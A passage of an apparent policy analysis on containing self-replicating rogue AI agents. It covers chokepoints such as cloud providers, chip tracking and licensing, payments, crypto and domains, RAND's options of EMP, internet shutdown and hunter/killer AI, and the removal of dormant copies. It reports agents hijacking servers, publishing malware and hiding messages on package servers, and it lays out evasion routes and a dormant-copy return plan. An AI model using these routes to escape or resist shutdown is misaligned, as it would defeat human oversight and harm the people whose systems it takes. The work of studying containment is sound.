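The US rules that took effect in November 2026 require customer checks for a different reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, wanted to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by renting the chips in other countries (BIS, 2026). Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

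The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100, a common 80-gigabyte accelerator, is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, enough to run 54 copies of the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. The rule would therefore miss a single copy even if a Chinese company had rented the servers, and it does not apply to an agent with no link to the listed countries.

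It may still produce useful records. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep evidence of how foreign data centres check their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. A separate January rule (Federal Register, 2026) makes strict customer checks a condition of licences to sell certain chips to China. All these checks are about who owns the customer, so they would not reveal that an agent had opened the account in a real company's name.

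The November rule may also face legal challenges. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clear authority over such rentals. The House passed the bill, but by November it had been stuck in the Senate for over ten months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. The November rule also formally removed an export category for model weights, created in January 2025 under a wider rule that BIS had said it would not enforce.

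Agents could avoid these rules by running on private servers or with cloud providers the rules don't cover. Suspensions are most likely to harm customers whose servers an agent has taken over, because they lose their own work when the provider shuts down the copy. The provider could limit the damage by moving their data to a clean machine.

### Chip makers, location checks and operating licences

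A chip maker normally has little contact with a processor after selling it. In 2025 Nvidia, which makes most AI accelerators, introduced software that lets data-centre operators monitor their processors, including where they are. The software was optional at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* reported that the software has no kill switch.

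On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software, Fleet Intelligence, at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold, and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

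The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The general method relies on the speed of light, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in a known place sends a processor a message and receives the answer 5 milliseconds later, the processor is at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A slow connection can make a processor seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer. The processor also has to sign its answer with a secret key, or another machine could reply for it.

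Location checks on processors were designed to catch smugglers. They would not detect an agent taking over a server in an approved data centre, because the processors stay where they are. Location data would be more useful after a copy has been traced to particular processors, when responders could use it to work out which country's authorities to call.

A law on chip tracking was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb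 China's access to AI chips*.

How much this would help in an emergency depends on which method the department chooses. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows delay-based location checks, but also on-site audits and, for some US-run companies, periodic certificates that all the chips are accounted for. An audit from six months ago would be nearly useless to someone looking for a copy today. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the inspections in the March 2026 version are "periodic", so owners could move chips before the inspectors arrive, and that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the bill's wording supports both points.

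The chip industry's main trade group called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing, but its decision to require tracking software a few weeks later is better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible.

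None of these measures lets anyone switch off a processor. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a chip that would. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes this "secure, governable" chip, which would run only with a valid operating licence. Whoever issued the licences could stop a copy by refusing to renew them for the processors running it.

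How quickly processors stopped would depend on the length of their licences. Suppose licences last 30 days and expire on different dates. If the issuer refused to renew them for a group of suspect processors, the average one would keep running for 15 days. Copies that doubled daily could multiply about 33,000-fold in that time, if they found enough machines. For the number of such copies to fall, the average delay would have to be under 1.44 days, so licences would have to last less than about three days. But with licences that short, a three-day failure at the issuer would stop every licensed processor, including those in hospitals and emergency services.

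Nvidia objects to any such switch, arguing that it would give hackers a way into the chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may not want processors that Washington can disable. But its argument is stronger for AI containment than for smuggling, because an AI agent may be unusually good at hacking. An agent that stole the issuer's signing key could license its own processors indefinitely, and perhaps cut off everyone else's.

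The think tank acknowledged that existing technology would have to be hardened against attempts to bypass it, and that countries with access to the chips would need to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips had the mechanism. Chips already in use would remain outside the scheme for years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares control of AI chips with control of uranium, and calls for governments to know reliably where high-end chips are. The comparison works best for the largest models, because a small model can run on a laptop and does not need special hardware the way a nuclear bomb needs special material.

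### Model hosts and API providers

An agent doesn't need its own copy of a model if it can use someone else's over the internet. Companies sell this access through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to a model and receive the reply. The program that directs the agent can then run on almost any computer.

API providers are well placed to stop such agents. They can see every request and reply and can cancel an account's access key within minutes. If several accounts behave alike, a provider can block them together. The agent can escape by installing an open-weight model or moving to another provider, so providers would have to quickly share what they know. If the key was stolen, cancelling it also cuts off the customer it belongs to and any products that depend on it.

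Model hosts, such as Hugging Face, store weights for others to download. A host can remove a model in minutes and may have records of who downloaded it, which could help locate other copies. But copies already downloaded keep working, and a running copy can send its weights directly to another machine, as the replicas in Palisade's tests did. Removing a popular model would also break legitimate software that downloads it automatically.

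Hosts can do more if someone has uploaded stolen weights from a private model. They can check each uploaded file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, against a list from the developer. But compressing the weights changes the fingerprint completely, so the host would then have to compare the parameters instead.

### Accounts and credentials

Agents need accounts for much of what they do outside their own machines. Companies that provide email addresses, phone numbers and logins can see when an account was opened and where it is used from, and can suspend it almost immediately. But a single careless provider can let an agent get around these controls, as happened when Anthropic's Mythos 5 found an email service that did not require a phone number.

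Some companies now sell tools for blocking an agent's credentials. Axios describes one called Agent Kill Switch, from MuleSoft, which is part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can stop a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true for agents that get their credentials through MuleSoft, but the product cannot block passwords an agent has stolen elsewhere.

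Access may continue even after an issuer cancels the right credential. Many services check a temporary pass only for a valid signature and an expiry time, so they accept it until it expires. A pass valid for an hour gives an agent up to an hour to create another way in. Passes that expire sooner reduce this risk but put more load on the system that issues them, and everyone loses access if that system fails.

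Cancelling credentials limits what an agent can reach but does not stop a copy that already has a machine to run on. The legitimate owner of a stolen account also loses access and has to prove to the provider that they are not the agent.

### Payments and cryptocurrency

A copy running on a rented machine needs money to keep running. A thousand copies of a one-processor model would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day at the prices in the Palisade tests. At the price Air and colleagues give for their two-processor model, the 14 accelerators for Mistral Large 4 would cost about $840 to $1,340 a day. Stolen card details could easily cover a few copies, but a large population would need a steady income, and regular payments leave traceable records.

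Banks and card companies can see that trail, and they usually know who is behind an account. They can refuse a payment immediately and can often freeze an account the same day, if the law allows it. Wrongly freezing an account can leave people unable to pay their rent or staff. Freezing an account also doesn't stop the machine at once, because the cloud provider may not notice the missing payment until the next bill.

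Cryptocurrency weakens these controls. Its transactions are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and no central company approves or refuses them. To receive money, an agent only has to generate a pair of cryptographic keys, and it can create any number of addresses. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that this could make harmful agents very hard to stop. Nobody can normally reverse a payment, and an address does not reveal whether a person or an AI controls it.

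They also worry about smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that release payment automatically when set conditions are met. A supplier could sell computing power through one without knowing the buyer was an AI. Because payment is guaranteed, neither side has to trust the other. Some developers already run agents on decentralised networks of machines, which would leave responders with no single provider to contact.

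An AI agent has already held cryptocurrency worth more than $1 million. People gave the agent, called Terminal of Truths, a wallet containing a new currency and told it about the currency. The agent promoted the currency online, and its holding rose in value. At that price, the holding would pay to run a copy of Mistral Large 4 for two to three years, although selling so much would probably drive the price down. The agent did not set out on its own to raise money, but the case shows that an agent can attract money without committing a crime.

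The issuers of USDC and Tether, two widely used cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, can freeze particular holdings. Marino and Juels's claim that blockchain accounts can never be frozen is therefore too strong, as their own examples show. Exchanges can refuse to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and companies that hold customers' keys for them can block withdrawals. Because most ledgers are public, investigators who identify one address can follow the money to others. An agent can avoid these controls by using exchanges with lax identity checks, sending money through "mixers" that hide where it came from, or paying suppliers directly in cryptocurrency.

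Marino and Juels propose spending limits, approval by several parties and human confirmation of unusual transactions. They note that many of these safeguards must be in place before an agent gets access. The safeguards could work well for wallets that companies give to their own agents, but an agent that creates its own keys can leave them out.

Payment controls don't affect a copy running on a hijacked machine, because the machine's owner pays for the power and hardware. The owner may notice a higher bill, so customers' spending alerts are a cheap way to detect some of these copies.

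### Domain names and internet providers

Copies that need instructions or need to coordinate must find one another online. If they use a fixed domain name, the registrar that sold it can see the buyer's contact and payment details and can suspend the name, usually within hours. The copies then lose contact but keep running. They can avoid losing contact by preparing spare names, connecting directly by IP address, or leaving messages on an ordinary service, as OpenAI's agents did on the company's internal package server. If a suspended name belongs to a legitimate business, its website and email stop working too.

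Internet providers can see which addresses a customer's computer contacts and how much data it sends, but encryption usually hides the contents. The size of an upload can still reveal a model copy. At 20 megabits per second, uploading 119 gigabytes of weights takes about 13 hours, which might give a provider time to notice. Uploading a compressed 27-billion-parameter model of 13.5 gigabytes takes an hour and a half and looks much like a photo backup.

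An internet provider can disconnect a customer within minutes. This isolates the copy but also cuts off everyone else in the household or office, perhaps including their phones. Blocking an IP address can affect many unrelated people who share it. Limiting upload speeds would be less disruptive because it slows the spread of large models while leaving most browsing intact, but it would do little to slow small ones.

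### Whether cutting off supplies could work

Some AI safety researchers think cutting off an agent's resources would be fairly effective. They accept that agents could make money through crime but think it would be much easier to stop them from spending it on computing power. They also argue that agents become easier to detect as they do more work. Their case is strongest for large models on rented servers, where the agent needs a cloud account, a payment method and several expensive accelerators at once, and responders can stop the copy by blocking any of the three.

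Cutting off accounts, payments and computing power works much less well against agents on stolen machines and against small models. An agent that takes over a server needs no account or payment, and one that runs on a laptop doesn't need accelerators either. Hardware purchases may also be hard to prevent, since agents could recruit people to buy graphics cards in shops or set up fake companies. The customer checks in force in late 2026 would catch few of these purchases, because they focus on companies linked to China and other restricted countries.

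Others therefore think that responders could limit the scale of unsanctioned AI but not remove it entirely. Agents could split into many small cells with separate machines and money, and some countries might keep lax rules. But authorities could still deny the agents most of the world's processors, and the agents' position would get worse as new chips came under tighter control.

In the growth model from earlier, blocking only some copying could still help contain an outbreak. Suppose copies double daily, with half of the new ones on rented machines and half on stolen ones. If providers block 90 percent of the rentals, copying falls by 45 percent, and the number of copies would hold steady at an average survival time of 2.6 days instead of 1.44. Responders would have over a day longer to find each copy, which could decide whether the outbreak grows or shrinks. The benefit would be smaller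 if agents that could not rent machines stole more of them instead.

On balance, the second view fits the chokepoints better. But limiting scale would not make the remaining agents harmless. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need machines of their own, and a single copy with stolen credentials could still do serious damage.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, went further in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in September 2026, arguing that "self-sovereign" AI is inevitable. He uses the term, taken from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song, for agents that pay for their own computing, spread their weights across several providers and have no human owner. He thinks models will gain the necessary abilities as they become more useful, that no country can impose alignment on every AI company, and that some people will release such agents on purpose. He says he has met people who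 plan to.

These are good reasons to expect that someone will try and that some agents will survive for a time, but we can't infer from them how many. Ball is very unsure of the number, and thinks it may be small if operating independently is unprofitable. His prediction is therefore compatible with the view that interdiction can keep numbers low. A small population could persist for years if responders removed copies about as fast as new ones appeared.

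Ball regards the cost of computing as the only intrinsic limit on replication. Agents can avoid that cost by hijacking machines, as in the Palisade tests, though the number of suitable machines is also limited.

Ball opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents, arguing that it would push them from lawful work into crime, much as drug prohibition made the drug trade more dangerous. He would instead give agents permanent identifiers, shut criminal ones out of the legitimate economy and freeze their assets. He would also end anonymous access to large-scale cloud computing.

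His comparison with drugs assumes that agents respond to incentives as people do. Some might, but an agent that a person had instructed to spread might keep spreading even if it could earn money legally. Like a ban, his proposal depends on cloud companies and payment firms, which would have to turn away agents without identifiers. The main difference is that lawful agents without owners could keep their accounts. That could give some agents a reason to stay visible, but it would also increase the number of legitimate agents that look like unsanctioned ones, and responders would have to rely on the identifiers to tell them apart.

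### The chokepoints compared

Suppliers would do best to act together. If a cloud company suspends one server and the payment firm waits until the next day, the agent can use the same money to rent another server. Acting together takes preparation, however, and if suppliers mistake an innocent customer for the agent, they would cut that customer off from several services at once.

The speeds in the table are rough estimates that assume the supplier already knows its target and has the legal right to act. Finding the target will often take much longer.

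| Chokepoint | What it can see | What it can cut | Speed | What escapes | Who else is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Accounts, payments, processor use and traffic volume | Servers and accounts | Minutes | Copies on private servers, home computers or lax clouds | Customers whose servers agents have taken over |
| Chip makers | Sales, and the location of some processors | Future sales; no remote shutdown of Nvidia's chips in late 2026 | Weeks or months | Processors already sold; ordinary computers | Legitimate buyers |
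| Chip licence issuers (proposed) | Which processors request renewal | Licensed processors | Days or weeks, depending on the licence | Older chips and ordinary computers | Everyone who shares the processors |
| API providers | Requests, replies and accounts | Access to their models | Minutes | Agents that switch provider or run their own model | Owners of stolen keys |
| Model hosts | Uploads and downloads | New downloads | Minutes | Copies already downloaded | Users of the same model |
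| Credential issuers | Sign-ups and logins | Accounts and access | Minutes to hours | Copies that need no account; undetected stolen logins | Owners of stolen accounts |
| Banks and card companies | Names and payments | Payments and accounts | Minutes to a day | Stolen machines; cryptocurrency | People whose accounts they freeze by mistake |
| Crypto exchanges and dollar-linked currency issuers | Public transactions, and some identities | Conversions and some holdings | Hours | Other cryptocurrencies in an agent's own wallet | Holders of wrongly frozen funds |
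| Domain registrars | Names and buyers' details | Domain names | Hours | Copies that use spare names, direct addresses or ordinary services | Businesses that share the name |
| Internet providers | Addresses contacted and data volume | Connections | Minutes | Small transfers; copies that keep running offline | Households, offices and others who share an address |

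## Measures of global reach: internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulse and AI against AI

If agents have spread to stolen servers and home computers around the world, suppliers cannot stop them all by closing accounts one at a time. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three last resorts that might reach them all at once: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI programs that spread to fight the rogue AI.

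Vermeer chose these options because they might have global reach and because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice. The rogue AI he has in mind is far more dangerous than the agents of 2026. It controls important systems, can survive without people to maintain its machines, and poses an imminent threat to humanity and the US government. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so his findings are not evidence against them. He also excludes high-powered microwave weapons and attacks on power stations, because he thinks both would be difficult to use on a global scale.

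### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth releases gamma rays that knock electrons out of molecules in the air. The Earth's magnetic field deflects the electrons, and their motion sends a pulse of radio energy to the ground over a very wide area. The pulse creates voltages in wires, which can disrupt or destroy connected electronics.

Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, describes three parts of the pulse. The early part rises within billionths of a second and can damage electronics. The middle part is much weaker and resembles the effect of nearby lightning. The final part is slow, resembles a severe solar storm and can damage power transformers. Vermeer focuses on the early part.

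The United States saw the effect in 1962, when it exploded a 1.45-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*. *Impact Analysis of High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Coupling Effects* puts Hawaii over 1,445 kilometres from the explosion and mentions more than 300 reports of damaged equipment.

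Vermeer takes most of his technical figures from *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a study of the US power grid. The standard figure for the peak field is 50,000 volts per metre, which would create 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long and could destroy small components. One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of those would receive over three-quarters of the peak field.

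Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. At the same rate, covering all the world's land would take 1,500, close to the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States. Vermeer derived these rough figures from a single chart, and they leave little or no room for the affected areas to overlap. The detonations would also have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere needs an unknown period to recover after each one. An AI could use that period to protect its remaining hardware.

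Vermeer argues that the option would make sense only if the pulse disabled enough equipment, the United States had enough suitable weapons, the attack hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's ability to survive, and other nuclear powers refrained from massive retaliation.

Buildings make the damage very hard to predict. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold, so the same one-centimetre wire would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Concrete and masonry provide less protection, though still a significant amount. Vermeer thinks the materials and design of large computing facilities may shield them especially well. Long cables weaken a building's protection because they collect more energy and carry it indoors. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, tested the digital relays that detect faults in power grids. EEI's *EPRI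 EMP Report Grid Security Key Messages* says the relays generally withstood direct exposure but were vulnerable to surges through their cables. EPRI studied only the transmission system, according to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, so its results do not show what would happen to AI servers.

A pulse might do more damage to an AI by cutting off its electricity, but experts disagree about how long a blackout would last. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* says that EPRI found a regional voltage collapse possible but found no support for a nationwide blackout lasting months or years. EPRI expected only 3 to 21 large transformers to be at risk. The Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* reports that a US commission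 warned in 2004 of widespread, long-lasting damage to unprotected equipment. In OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), members of a US defence task force objected that relying on EPRI's methods would leave the grid without effective protection. EPRI's laboratory tests are valuable evidence, but EPRI had support from more than 60 utilities, which have an interest in avoiding expensive protection.

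The pulse is an unattractive weapon against AI whichever side is right. If EPRI is right, most power might return fairly soon, and data centres could run on backup generators in the meantime. If its critics are right, the blackout could last long enough to stop the generators, but people would also lose the electricity they need to survive and respond. In either case, copies stored on disconnected disks would be among the most likely to survive.

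The number of nuclear weapons needed for an electromagnetic pulse attack depends on whether responders know where the copies are. The United States probably has enough for a small set of targets, such as one country's data centres, but responders who know the locations can cut the power instead, with much less harm and no nuclear explosions. A pulse seems most useful when they don't know the locations, but the attack would then have to cover the largest area.

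The most serious objection is the risk of nuclear retaliation. Other governments would see American warheads disabling their infrastructure and could reasonably conclude that a nuclear war had begun. Washington would have to convince them beforehand that it was not starting one, perhaps over communications that the AI had already compromised. Smith and colleagues found that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted China's help against the AI. An unannounced nuclear attack would make that help almost impossible to get. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, particularly if the attack had to be global.

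### Shutting down the internet

Responders would shut down the internet to stop agents from copying themselves to new machines and coordinating with one another. This would not remove the copies already running. Vermeer considers attacks on three parts of the internet, and responders could combine these attacks.

The internet consists of many separately run networks. Each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, using a shared system called the border gateway protocol, and networks use these announcements to route traffic. If a network withdraws its announcements, other networks can no longer send traffic to it. A mistake involving this protocol took Facebook offline in 2021.

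A small group of companies runs the internet's backbone, its main long-distance networks. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, but no official list of them exists and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems might also detect the change and reverse it automatically. Controlling only the American companies might isolate the United States from other countries, but it would not stop model copies already inside the country.

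The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level consists of 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run on nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks the system might be the easier target. But many other computers keep copies of the root servers' records, so most names would keep working for about a day after the root servers shut down.

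The physical network is the hardest to shut down. Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Traffic is concentrated, so losing the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most of it. But large companies have private connections that bypass the public exchanges, and satellites would keep some links open even if every undersea cable failed.

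A capable AI might not need the services that responders had cut. It could save numerical addresses beforehand so that it could connect without domain names, and it might find new routes through networks it controlled. Current agents would probably struggle more. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, needed an email provider and a public software library to publish its malicious package. But narrower measures should be enough to stop an agent like that, and an AI dangerous enough to justify a global shutdown would also be among the most likely to get around it.

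People would lose much of what they use to run financial systems, public safety, traffic control and the military. They would also have to find and remove the remaining copies without the internet.

### AI against AI

The third option is to release programs that compete with the rogue AI or remove it. Vermeer credits his colleague Edward Geist with the concept of "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine, adapt to each new environment and use up processing power that the rogue AI needs. The machines' owners would lose that processing power too. A "hunter/killer" program would instead find the AI on infected machines and delete it.

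Both types would need to break into computers and keep running there. Vermeer assumes developers could build these abilities, because the rogue AI would already have them. It is much less clear whether digital vermin could adapt fast enough to compete with a powerful AI trying to remove them. They should ideally have a kill switch for use after the crisis, but he treats this as optional because the AI might find and use it.

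Hunter/killer programs need to stay under human control, but a program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI may also be independent enough to ignore its operators. If it did, responders would face a second unsanctioned system, with excellent hacking abilities and access to a great deal of hardware. Restricting the program would make this less likely, but could put it at a disadvantage against the rogue AI, which would not be under the same restrictions.

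Hardware might make up for some of that disadvantage. The rogue AI might have to steal processing power from many scattered machines, while the hunter/killer could use whole data centres. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he was even more sceptical than Vermeer of using AI to keep AI in check.

A simple version of this approach caused serious problems in 2003. That August, a worm (a program that spreads between computers without users doing anything) called Blaster spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A week later, somebody released another worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair. But Welchia generated so much traffic while searching for more machines to infect that it disrupted whole networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's systems.

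Welchia caused this damage while doing what its author apparently intended, so a hunter/killer could be harmful even if it never escaped control. Welchia's task was also much easier, because Blaster did not adapt or resist removal, and nobody had a legitimate reason to keep it. A hunter/killer that deleted every copy of an open-weight model would also destroy copies that people held lawfully. To spare those copies, it would need to work out what each one was doing, which is much harder than recognising a file.

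Welchia's author programmed it to remove itself at the start of 2004. An expiry date is a simple kill switch, but an AI that controlled a machine could make a hunter/killer delete itself by setting the machine's clock forward.

Defenders can avoid some of these risks by running AI only on machines whose owners have agreed to it. Hugging Face did this when it used an open-weight model on its own hardware to analyse the July attack. A program that does not spread cannot flood the internet with copies of itself, but it cannot clean machines whose owners do nothing.

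Gruetzemacher would use hunter/killer programs and digital vermin mainly after containment, because they cannot quickly cut off the computers, networks and power that a rogue AI depends on. He agrees that a hunter/killer would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target.

### Vermeer's conclusions

Vermeer concludes that the existing technical options probably would not work reliably against an AI that had spread around the world. He considers AI tools more promising than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse, but highly speculative. He argues that countries should plan and coordinate in advance, because this could make rapid local, regional and national responses possible, and that preventing such a crisis is extremely important, since there may be no effective way to end one.

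He also suggests using the options in layers, starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, with the pulse as a last resort. But the layers could interfere with one another. A hunter/killer needs a network to reach infected machines, so shutting down the internet would also stop it from spreading. A pulse might destroy the data centres the hunter/killer runs on. Adding measures could therefore weaken the response unless responders plan their order and timing carefully.

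The case for planning ahead seems stronger than the case for rejecting every large-scale measure. Vermeer tests whether one country could act alone, everywhere and at short notice. Dropping any of those conditions would make some measures more practical. For example, several countries could agree beforehand to disconnect particular networks rather than the whole internet.

### Whether partial disruption would be enough

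Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, argues that responders could disrupt an AI's network without shutting it down completely. He concedes that copies would probably continue to spread globally.

Partial disruption would hinder agents from copying model weights more than from exchanging messages. If it limited each agent to one megabit per second, copying the 119 gigabytes of weights from the Palisade tests would take about 11 days, and copying a compressed model of 13.5 gigabytes would take about 30 hours. But a 2,000-word message would take only a tenth of a second, so agents could still coordinate. They could also copy themselves at full speed within a data centre whose internal network still worked.

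The earlier growth model shows how this could affect an outbreak. Suppose that copies would double every six hours if nobody removed them, a copying rate of 2.77 a day, and that each copy survives one day on average.

| Effect of the disruption | New copies per copy per day | Removals per copy per day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.77 | 1.0 | Numbers double every 9 hours |
| Copying falls by 50% | 1.39 | 1.0 | Numbers double every 1.8 days |
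| Copying falls by 70% | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1,000 copies fall to one in about 41 days |
| Copying falls by 70% and removals by 50% | 0.83 | 0.5 | Numbers double every 2.1 days |

Gruetzemacher is therefore right that a partial shutdown can help. In this example, cutting copying by 70 percent is enough to make the number of copies fall. But the disruption would have to last about six weeks to reduce 1,000 copies to one, and it would fail if it slowed the responders too much. They would need ways to find copies, send instructions and reach infected machines without relying on the networks they had disrupted.

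### Preparing society for outages

A six-week disruption would do enormous harm if hospitals, food suppliers and power companies were not ready. Gruetzemacher therefore calls for "resilience to containment measures", which means preparing society to survive the restrictions needed to contain an AI. He prioritizes food, medicine and electricity, and considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after global disasters.

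Preparation could also make leaders more willing to act. Suppose a network disruption would cost $1 trillion whether or not the threat is real, and would avert $2 trillion of harm if it is. The disruption is then worthwhile only if the probability of a real threat is above 50 percent. If preparation cuts the cost to $500 billion, the threshold falls to 25 percent, and leaders can act sooner, on weaker evidence.

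A lower threshold also means more false alarms, and less disruptive shutdowns may tempt governments that already cut internet access to silence their opponents. These risks are good reasons to limit who can order a shutdown, but not to leave hospitals and food supplies unprepared. The same preparations would help after a cyberattack, a solar storm or another faulty update like CrowdStrike's. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

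A backup satellite network could keep a hospital connected, but agents might use it too. Preparations such as food and medicine stocks, manual controls and local records that work offline do not have this problem. Radios and private communication lines would still be necessary, but they should be separate from the networks that agents can reach.

Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to deter advanced AI systems from trying to seize control. Such a system would have less reason to try if it believed people could carry out a severe shutdown and survive it. This argument applies only to AI that plans and weighs the chance of failure. Resilience might not deter an agent that was only following an instruction to replicate, but it would still reduce the harm caused by a shutdown to stop that agent.

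He describes resilience as more politically feasible than slowing AI development. That may be true of small projects, but preparing a whole country for weeks without normal networks would be expensive. He also says no country has acted on the research into food supplies after a catastrophe, which makes his optimism harder to accept.

### What evidence would settle the disagreement

Vermeer and Gruetzemacher agree on the need for advance preparation and disagree mainly about how useful incomplete measures would be. Researchers could answer part of that question by letting agents try to replicate on an isolated test network, then gradually reducing its speed, removing the domain name system and closing some routes. The results would support Gruetzemacher if copying fell sharply while responders could still work, and Vermeer's pessimism if agents quickly found other routes or responders lost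 more capacity than the agents did. Tests with current agents could not establish how useful such measures would be against the much more capable AI that Vermeer describes.

Large internet outages could provide evidence about costs and how networks reroute traffic. Planned exercises would be more useful for measuring preparation, because organisers could disconnect the office of a hospital or food distributor from the internet and see how long essential work continued. If most essential services could manage for only a day or two, a measure that needed six weeks would be unusable in practice, however well it slowed the agents.

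A sealed test could also put a restricted hunter/killer against an unrestricted opponent, with different amounts of hardware on each side. This would show whether extra computing power can make up for the restrictions, which is the main uncertainty in Vermeer's most promising option.

Electromagnetic pulses are harder to test. Laboratories can expose servers and cables to strong fields, but Vermeer sees no practical way to learn the overall effect without setting off a real pulse. These tests could rule the option out if they showed that ordinary data centres were well protected. If the tests did not rule it out, they still would not show how other nuclear powers would respond.

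## Removing the remaining copies and lifting the restrictions

Restrictions severe enough to stop a spreading AI also hurt the people living under them, so governments will want to lift them as soon as they can. If a copy has survived, lifting the restrictions gives it back the networks and processors it needs. One copy that doubled daily would become about 1,000 in ten days. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to finish neutralizing the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions.

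After an accident, such as a feedback loop among agents, responders may only have to shut down whatever connected them. An adversarial system is harder to remove because it can prepare to survive and may still be running after it is contained. Gruetzemacher warns that it could try to deceive or persuade the people sent to remove it. He thinks recovery could begin with containment alone, but would be much easier and less painful once the threat is gone. OpenAI's failed clean-up in July 2026 was a small-scale example of restarting before the threat was gone.

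### Dormant copies

A dormant copy is only a stored file, so it lacks most of the signs that reveal a running copy. Some dormant copies could exist without any agent planning them. Companies back up their servers automatically, so a company that restored a hijacked server from last month's backup might restore the copy too.

Gruetzemacher describes how an agent could plan its return. Before containment, the agent divides its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a program that monitors the news. When governments start to relax the restrictions, the program restarts the agent, which now has information about how its first attempt failed. He offers this as an example of what an adversary might do, and notes that it would take long-term planning and access to a great many devices.

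The plan has other weaknesses. A very large model would run extremely slowly on home computers. At least one copy of every piece of the weights has to survive. The waiting program also has to keep running, which gives investigators something to find. A complete copy on an unplugged disk has none of these problems, but it stays harmless until a person connects it.

Responders can't realistically remove every copy of an open-weight model, since people can lawfully download and keep it. They can shut down the unsanctioned agents and clean the machines those agents took over, but they can't stop someone from starting new agents with the same weights.

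### What an empty search can show

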